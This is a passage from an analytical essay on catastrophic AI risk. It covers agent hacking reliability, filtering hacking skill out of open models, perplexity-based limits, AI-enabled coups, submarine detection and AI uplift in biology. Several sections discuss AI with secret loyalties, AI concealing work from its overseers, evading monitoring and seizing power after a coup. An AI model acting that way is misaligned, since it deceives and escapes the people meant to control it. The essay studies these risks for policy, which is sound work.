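A model can do single steps very well and still fail at a long task. TechInformed describes a government test in which AI agents attacked a simulated company network. The later steps took longer and required more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, but it completed the whole attack at least once. The testers judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

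A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can try again. If an attack has 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it will complete about 21 percent of its attempts (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 91 percent (1 − (1 − 0.21)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91).

Attempts are also getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the best models stopped improving.

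The calculation assumes that failures are independent and do little to set the agent back. An agent that misunderstands a system may make the same mistake every time. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then fix the vulnerability, and a failed laboratory experiment can use up weeks and scarce materials. Unreliability is therefore a better safeguard where each attempt leaves traces or needs physical work than where an agent can practise in private on a copy of the target software.

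This safeguard is also weakening. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, at no less than 16 hours of work, close to the limit of what its tests could measure, according to an article on 53AI. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. The gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025.

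K3's weakness at exploits didn't last long either. It solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test, and its successor solved 81 percent about three months later. In hacking, at least, a gap in a model's abilities has tended to delay the danger by months. A gap could last much longer in a field where progress depends on slow experiments, unless people supply the missing ability themselves.

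### Taking one skill out

Moonshot got that 81 percent after trying to make the model worse at hacking. It was about to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and could not recall them once people had downloaded them. According to Maier, the company removed security material from the general training data and the reinforcement learning, but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the result with a version trained with that material included.

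The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of its choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

- 33.3 percent for the predecessor, Kimi K3;
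- 90.5 percent for K3.1 Pro without the cuts;
- 81 percent for K3.1 Pro as released;
- 85.7 percent for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model seems to have kept its ordinary programming ability. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.

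Most of the skill apparently came from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Finding a flaw takes much the same understanding whether the goal is to exploit it or to fix it. The experiment doesn't show the most that filtering could do, because K3.1 Pro was trained further from K3 and inherited whatever K3 had learned about security. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing open models past what closed models could already do, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

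Dangerous knowledge in biology may be easier to separate from general ability, because more of the danger lies in specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. Their models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted attempts to teach the knowledge back with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text (a token is a word or part of a word). But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit. The models were also small, and a much stronger one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn.

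### What thresholds assume

Company safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for specific skills. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, a list similar to the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Anthropic also used a general measure, a version of the Epoch index, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy.

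The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from September 2026, relies much more on generality. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, it defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

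An expert virology system with no ability to plan would probably meet neither definition, even if it could help a terrorist kill millions. A harmless system with broad human-level skills would meet the first. The bill partly addresses this problem by creating a federal agency to monitor advanced models and supervise the removal of specific dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and resisting shutdown. Moonshot's result suggests that a dangerous skill may be difficult to remove when it develops from one as useful as programming.

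The bill would also outlaw "precursor" traits, signs that a system is on the way to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. A warning sign is useful only if it appears before the danger does, so a ban on warning signs will catch some systems that are not yet dangerous. Supporters could reply that this is the point of a precautionary law, but they would then have to defend banning products that people use now.

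### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a yardstick that ignores particular skills altogether. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, an L of 0.69 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

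Pachocki proposed on 22 November that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the measure in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called it the "closest approximation of model IQ" but didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

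The case for watching perplexity is that it captures the common factor behind many skills and has been changing quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. L fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

But the figure doesn't show which skills a model will have. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when L reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data, but says he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. A limit on perplexity could therefore be far too loose to prevent dangerous skill in virology while needlessly restricting all other skills.

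Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes these drawbacks and gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Kaplan's first objection to a limit on loss is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Finally, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks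 is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend.

Other evidence supports the first objection. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all of the progress came from later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same of closed models, but if it holds for them, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

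Comparing companies is also awkward. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit than they are. Measuring the loss per character would remove this distortion.

Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are specific abilities, so his scheme is a compromise between a general threshold and a list of skills. Anthropic has also adopted a rule tied to AI research, under which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

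Both companies' proposals are mainly about keeping control of AI that might improve itself, and neither sets a separate limit for virology. A model that was superb at designing viruses, mediocre at everything else and perfectly obedient could stay within all the limits they do set.

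## How people can supply the goals and plans a system lacks

One critic of Carlsmith argues that his framework leaves out a second route to catastrophe. The critic accepts that a catastrophe requires advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, but holds that people and AI can supply these between them. For example, an obedient AI that is superb at designing viruses does nothing until someone gives it a task, but it might contribute only the capability while its users make the plans and understand the political situation. If AI becomes extremely skilled at particular tasks well before it becomes a good strategist, this kind of catastrophe could come first.

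### Dividing an agent into parts

An effective agent needs a goal, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and some means of acting. One person usually has all four, but people often divide them among themselves. A patient who follows a doctor's treatment plan supplies the goal and the action, while the doctor supplies the plan and the understanding of the disease. An employee who builds a website for a client works out how to do it without knowing all the client's reasons for wanting it. The executor of a will supplies almost everything except the goal, which the deceased chose.

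AI systems already make plans for goals that people supply. Navigation software plans a route to the destination a driver enters, and a chat model can draft a plan that its user carries out. A planner doesn't have to share the goal, just as homeowners can work out how a burglar would break in without wanting to steal anything.

It is less clear whether developers can build a very strong general planner with no goals of its own. Training might produce goals as a side effect, or a developer might build them in deliberately. Either way, the user would not be the only source of goals, and the system's own goals could distort the plans it gives users.

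### A paperclip maximiser with a human planner

The critic's main example modifies the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In the original, an APS system turns all available matter into paperclips, including people. In the modified version, a person has to do much of the work:

1. A developer builds a system that is extremely good at optimising paperclip production but can't plan strategically or understand its situation.
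2. Someone who wants power takes charge of it. This person writes step-by-step plans that exploit its skill and steps in whenever the operation needs strategic judgement.
3. The same person hides the system from anyone who might interfere, and deploys it more widely as their power grows.
4. Everyone else dies or permanently loses any say in the future.

Müller and Cannon asked how a system like AlphaGo could ever become a threat outside its game. One answer is that a person can use the system's output elsewhere.

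The example is less convincing about how the person gets from the second step to the fourth. Skill at making paperclips would give its owner a very profitable factory, but that is far less than control of the world. The argument holds only if the system's skill is itself a source of power, such as hacking or weapons design. Changing the goal also makes extinction less likely, because someone who wants to rule usually wants subjects, whereas Bostrom's machine kills people to use their atoms.

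### Objections

If a person supplies the planning and awareness, the person and the AI together have all three APS properties. Carlsmith's defenders can therefore correctly say that the example only moves agency from the AI to the person, but it still counts against the strict claim that the AI itself must be an agent.

The critic replies that whether people or the AI supply the agency still matters in practice, for three reasons. Governments can use police, courts and access controls against people, but stopping an AI from developing dangerous goals is an unsolved technical problem. People who direct an AI also have to communicate with it and move resources, which investigators may notice. And one person can direct only a limited number of systems. *Converging Risks*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (2026), likewise advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats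 humans, AI systems or a combination of the two as the relevant actor.

The first two differences depend heavily on who the person is. Police can arrest a criminal who rents an AI system, but they may take orders from a president who misuses one. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may leave fewer traces than a rogue AI that needs a data centre.

Another objection is that this is the familiar problem of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own. People spent years planning the attack and gathering intelligence. The worm had to operate without them once it was inside the plant's network, but they had already chosen its target and what it would do there.

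The critic answers that AI differs from earlier weapons because one system can be useful in many fields, because anyone who has a copy can make more at almost no cost, and because the systems keep improving. But the point about breadth undermines the narrow-skill claim. If AI is unusually dangerous because one system can help with science, persuasion and strategy, then much of the danger comes from its generality, even if little comes from agency. The point about copying applies to narrow systems too, but only to their software, since an attacker can't copy a laboratory or a missile in the same way. A familiar kind of risk can still be large, as it is with nuclear weapons, which have no agency either.

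The third objection is that people who misuse AI might cause a terrible disaster but not an existential one. The critic replies that if one person and a few allies ruled forever, the rest of humanity would have lost control of its future, and that the rulers could also exterminate everyone else. But this assumes the regime would be permanent, which is the point in dispute. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates a stable worldwide dictatorship that relies on tool AI as moderately to highly severe but implausible. He thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely, and that it would be neither existential nor robust. He rates war higher on both severity and plausibility. Martin says his ratings rest on intuition, so they carry limited weight.

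A dictatorship is also hard to make permanent if a person has to supply its goals, because dictators die and their successors may quarrel or change course. A ruler could build AI that enforces the same goals forever, but after the ruler's death that AI would be pursuing a fixed goal with nobody directing it. People can supply the agency for a catastrophe, and perhaps for extinction if they have a weapon that kills everyone quickly, but a dictatorship that lasts indefinitely might require AI that is itself an agent.

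### How many systems one person can direct

The critic concedes that human attention limits this route in a way that doesn't apply to autonomous AI. The size of the limit depends on how often the systems need guidance. Suppose a person has T minutes a day for decisions, each decision takes t minutes, and each system needs f decisions a day. The number of systems the person can direct is then

N = T / (f × t).

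A person who works eight hours a day and spends ten minutes on each decision can direct one system that needs 48 decisions a day, 48 systems that each need one a day, or 336 that each need one a week. So one person can direct more systems as AI gets better at working alone. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects one engineer to do the work of many by handing most tasks to agents and keeping only those that agents can't yet do, such as running experiments or meeting people.

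This weakens the argument, because a system that needs guidance only once a week is doing most of its own planning. A person who saves time by checking less carefully also gives up some control. The Federation of American Scientists warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, which is strongest under time pressure. People who rely on AI for long enough may also lose the skills they need to check it. Someone with 336 systems might still choose the overall goal but have little idea how the systems were pursuing it.

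People can direct only so much at once, but this limit hardly matters for some disasters. A group that needs one virus design has to direct only one system. The limit matters more to someone who wants to govern a hostile population, which takes constant decisions in thousands of places. A government can assign more people to make those decisions, but any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist.

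### Who supplies what in one operation

In the critic's more realistic scenario, an intelligence agency has an AI system that is extraordinarily skilled at hacking, manipulation and strategic analysis. The agency uses it to break into a rival government's computers, influence what the public believes, and make the country dependent on services that only the agency can provide. The table shows how people and the AI might divide the work at first, and what would change if the AI took over each part.

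| Part | At first | If the AI takes it over |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agency's leaders decide to dominate the rival. | The leaders can't end the operation by changing their minds. |
| Plan | Officers choose targets and timing, and respond to setbacks. | The operation moves faster, but officers may approve plans they don't understand. |
| Skill | The AI finds software flaws and writes messages that persuade people. | It already supplies this. Without it, the agency is limited to ordinary espionage. |
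| Execution | Operators start each intrusion and decide when to continue. | One officer can run many intrusions, and fewer people are in a position to refuse. |
| Concealment | Officers hide the work from the rival, the courts and most colleagues. | Fewer people can leak it, but the AI could also hide things from the officers. |

The operation becomes more dangerous as the AI takes over planning, execution and concealment, even if the leaders still set its goals. The AI becomes the kind of independent agent that Carlsmith fears only if the first row changes. But an AI that handled the other four rows by itself would be far from narrow, since it would have to write code, understand foreign politics and deceive investigators. The agency could instead use several specialised systems, with its officers passing work between them, so that it wouldn't need a single general one.

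### Governments, armies and AI companies

Governments, armies and AI companies already have money, staff and access to the best systems, unlike most terrorists and lone attackers. They may also have a motive, since a leader can gain from seizing power in a way that nobody gains from a pandemic. Martin discusses a 2019 survey in which experts divided the probability of an AI catastrophe among several scenarios. Based on the medians, they gave about 40 percent in total to war, misuse and scenarios the survey hadn't listed. They were very unsure, with a median confidence of 2 out of 7.

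*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes in detail how such people might take over a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and engineers to keep its systems working. Any of these people can refuse, warn others or work badly on purpose. If AI can do their jobs and obeys one person, that person no longer needs their support. A very small group could then stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

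They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a military commander could openly replace staff with AI personally loyal to them. The leader of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. Or a few senior people could keep the best AI to themselves and use its superhuman skill at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until they were ready to act.

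In all three cases a person supplies the goal. The analysis is still poor support for the claim that narrow skill is enough, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with AI that is more broadly capable than people. Replacing a government's staff means replacing people who do thousands of different jobs. A less ambitious coup might need a much narrower range of skills. A president who already controls most of the state might only have to replace the troops who would refuse to fire on a crowd, and armed drones with limited skills could perhaps do that.

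The plotters would face serious obstacles, since they couldn't rehearse the coup, their opponents might have AI too, and people would still run much of the physical economy. To add to these obstacles, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

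Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers now provide. But governments may not accept a company's restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute over the company's usage policies. The Federation of American Scientists cites it as evidence that responsibility is not clearly divided between those who build AI and those who use it.

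Replacing people with AI is also risky for the plotters. Once they have dismissed the staff who might have resisted them, they have few people left to help them control the AI. If the AI turned out to have goals of its own, it would be in a much better position to keep the power it had seized for them, and the coup could end in an AI takeover.

### Finding nuclear submarines

A single military skill could be dangerous even without a coup or an AI agent. The clearest candidate is the ability to locate nuclear submarines, which Hendrycks and colleagues listed as a possible superweapon. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines are generally the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy because they are hard to find. If one country could find all of its rival's submarines, its leaders might be tempted to strike first,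 and the rival might be tempted to preempt them.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might help find submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might help by combining weak signals from many sources, including sonar, instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellites that look for faint wakes on the surface. Such a system would need no goals or understanding of politics, because it would produce a map and people would decide what to do with it.

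Experts disagree about how much AI could help people find submarines. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, argues that AI is making the ocean transparent, and Asia Times reports that he thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Of these, he found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without emitting a signal, would improve detection. He considers the improvement incremental and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

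Stefanick (*Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025) explains why better software has limited value for finding submarines. A more sensitive detector also produces more false alarms, and no algorithm can fully compensate for quieter submarines in a noisier ocean. Better sensors also help the defender. Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, where they can install and maintain equipment to detect the American submarines that hunt them. An attacker has to install and maintain its equipment in distant, hostile waters. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

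An attacker also needs to find nearly all of a country's submarines at once. *Asia Times* reports that Chinese articles claim one AI system cuts a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, point out that this would require many linked sensors and a great deal of target data. Even if the figure were right, a country with ten submarines at sea would have about a 40 percent chance that at least one survived (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), if their fates were independent. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent against each.

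Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the attacker would have to destroy land-based missiles at the same time. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to finding the trucks in satellite images, but the defender can respond cheaply with decoys, nets over roads and faster driving. Killing the rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation either, because British submarines carry sealed letters that may contain the prime minister's orders for that situation.

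Pimpale is more worried because he thinks the high cost of missile defence has protected deterrence more than the limits of physics have. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors, and its rival couldn't afford to keep up.

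Pimpale's argument is serious, but it depends on broad competence rather than a single skill. He assumes that AI can automate most of the intellectual labour in aerospace, from electrical engineering to legal compliance, though the AI wouldn't need goals of its own. His scenario would also take years to carry out, and rivals would see the satellites going up.

Better analysis of data that a country already collects would be much harder for rivals to notice. Winter-Levy thinks one side could therefore be temporarily vulnerable without knowing it, especially if AI advanced faster than militaries could adapt. He and Lalwani still expect deterrence to survive, partly because a president would have to risk the country on an untested system. But some strategists think an imperfect strike could be worthwhile if it meant losing two cities instead of 20. Leaders who took that view might strike with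 much less than 99 percent certainty.

The skill could also cause a disaster even if no AI system ever found a submarine. A government that feared AI could find its submarines might build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also makes an accidental war more likely. A false alarm could then kill millions of people.

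## Biology: what design and advice add to a human attacker

Biology is a better test than submarine tracking of whether skill without agency is enough for a catastrophe. A map of submarines is useful only to a country with the weapons to attack them, but a contagious disease spreads by itself, so a small group with no army could start an epidemic without planning anything further.

Biological design tools and general chat models could both help such a group. The design tools are narrow. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* defines them as models that learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and not from human language. They predict what a molecule or a genetic change will do, which replaces some laboratory trial and error. General chat models cover biology among many other subjects, and they can explain, plan and troubleshoot. Neither kind has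 goals of its own, and people still have to do much of the work.

| What an attacker needs | Help from design tools | Help from chat models | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | None | None | All of it |
| Background knowledge | Little, since users must know what to ask for | Explanations and summaries of published work | Judgement about which answers are wrong |
| A design | New candidates and predictions about them | Help with using the tools | The choice of what to build, and proof that it works |
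| Materials and equipment | None | General advice | Money, access and a way past sellers' checks |
| Laboratory work | Fewer candidates to test | Instructions and help when a step fails | Practice, time and physical skill |

### Toxic molecules

The best-known demonstration of a design tool's dangers comes from chemistry. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose MegaSyn software proposes new drugs. The software normally penalises molecules it predicts will be toxic. For the experiment, the company's researchers made it reward toxicity and look for molecules similar to a known nerve agent.

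According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a 2015 Mac produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent itself, other known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the experiment doesn't show that the new ones are as toxic as the software predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, concludes that the experiment shows how easily people can redirect such a tool. The software optimised a score in the same way whether a high score meant a medicine or a poison.

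*Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes Kosal, who points out that turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take advanced chemistry and engineering skills to make the substances and handle them safely. This is hard with known chemicals and harder with new ones, whose properties nobody has studied. Chemicals also don't spread from person to person, so an attacker would have to expose every victim, and a better poison would do little to bring deaths into the millions.

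### A working virus

In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns in DNA much as language models learn patterns in text. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* describes this as the first time generative AI had designed viable bacteriophage genomes.

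A genome is harder to design than a protein. As McCarty explains in *AI-Designed Phages*, a protein is a self-contained object, while even the simplest genome contains several genes. Those genes have to work together, so one bad interaction can ruin a design even if each gene looks sound on its own.

The researchers built nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 working viruses, according to CAS, a scientific information service. That is a success rate of about 5 percent. A mixture of the new viruses, unlike a comparable mixture of natural ones, killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus on which the researchers based their designs.

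The result is good evidence that a narrow system can design something that reproduces. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that the result raised concerns about similar work on small viruses that could cause pandemics. But the model couldn't predict which of its designs would work, and specialists had to build and test them. CAS reports that as genomes get longer, the number of designs to build and screen rises much faster than the cost of computing. For larger viruses, laboratory work would therefore limit an attacker more than access to AI would.

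### Checks on DNA orders

Laboratories usually buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and many of those companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into a physical object.

The checks flag sequences that resemble known threats, but a design tool can change a protein's sequence while keeping its predicted structure much the same. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether proteins rewritten this way would get through, and thousands did. The Microsoft-led team then worked with the screening providers on a fix. GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences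 in a second trial.

The remaining 3 percent is not an attacker's chance of success, because the researchers had only computer predictions of what the rewritten proteins would do, and many might not work at all. An attacker who tried one variant after another would also trigger many alarms.

An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre points out a more basic limit of the repair. Updated software can recognise disguised versions of known dangers, but a design tool might eventually produce a dangerous protein that resembles none of them. Screening software would then have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, which is much harder.

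### Advice on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures whether a chat model can give the kind of advice a colleague would give when an experiment goes wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which include images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and left out explicitly hazardous material.

The test is strict, and experts scored only 21.1 percent on the questions without images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers must identify exactly which ones are true. That allows between 16 and 1,024 possible answers, so guessing seldom works. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialties.

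Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several of the best models of mid-2025, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90 percent said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

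The 4.16 multiple sounds more dramatic than the underlying scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The multiple is an estimate from a statistical model, not the ratio of those two scores. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices didn't draw out much of what the models could provide.

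### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial gave a much less alarming result. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, organised the trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

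Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The people who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it, a difference well within chance. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. On average, they expected AI to raise the success rate from 12 percent to 27 percent.

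AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached that step. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

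So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The results make a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

Two earlier laboratory trials were far smaller, too small to show whether AI helps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists both in its comparison of past studies. One, by Anthropic, had eight people and found no benefit. The other was a randomised pilot with ten people, in which the AI group did somewhat better.

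### Why the results disagree

A written test measures what a model knows when an expert asks the question. Novices also have to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it in terms the model can use, and recognise a bad answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found the same problem in medicine. Models tested alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group.

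The models also made mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, worked with RAND researchers to re-examine the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on one task in which participants had to select components on a computer and then assemble them by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly but only 12 succeeded, which made physical skill look like the main obstacle.

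However, many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right components and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench was up to 12 out of 29 (41 percent) rather than 12 out of 56 (21 percent). If all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have had better laboratory skills.

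Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial could therefore show a larger benefit.

A low score on a written test is good evidence that a model can't give expert help, and companies used to rely on such scores to rule out danger. A high score shows only that the knowledge is available. A laboratory trial measures whether people can use that knowledge, but only for the people, tasks and models in the trial. Trials are also slow. According to a commentary for METR (2026) by a co-author of the Active Site trial, that trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, and companies released four leading models while it was running. The co-author also warns that a trial may understate the danger if participants are slow to learn how to use the AI.

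### Whether AI can teach laboratory skill

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and is usually learned through practice. Sceptics of the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks argue that the need for this knowledge protects the public, because a chatbot can describe a technique but can't give anyone manual skill or years of experience.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that tacit knowledge includes skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is common. In their view,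 the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills.

The Active Site trial seems to be weaker evidence against them than its failure rate suggests, because by their estimates its 156 hours (39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work) were barely enough time to learn a whole procedure. In the trial, 94 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though someone else had built and stocked the laboratory. But more than half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

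AI might shorten the learning by coaching people as they work. A user can photograph a failed experiment, ask what went wrong and try again. The faster progress with cells is some evidence that this helps. However, people who used AI more heavily or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at that task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone do a task may teach more than reading about it. It is therefore plausible that AI can coach people in routine skills, but there is little evidence so far that it can teach the judgement that takes experts years to acquire.

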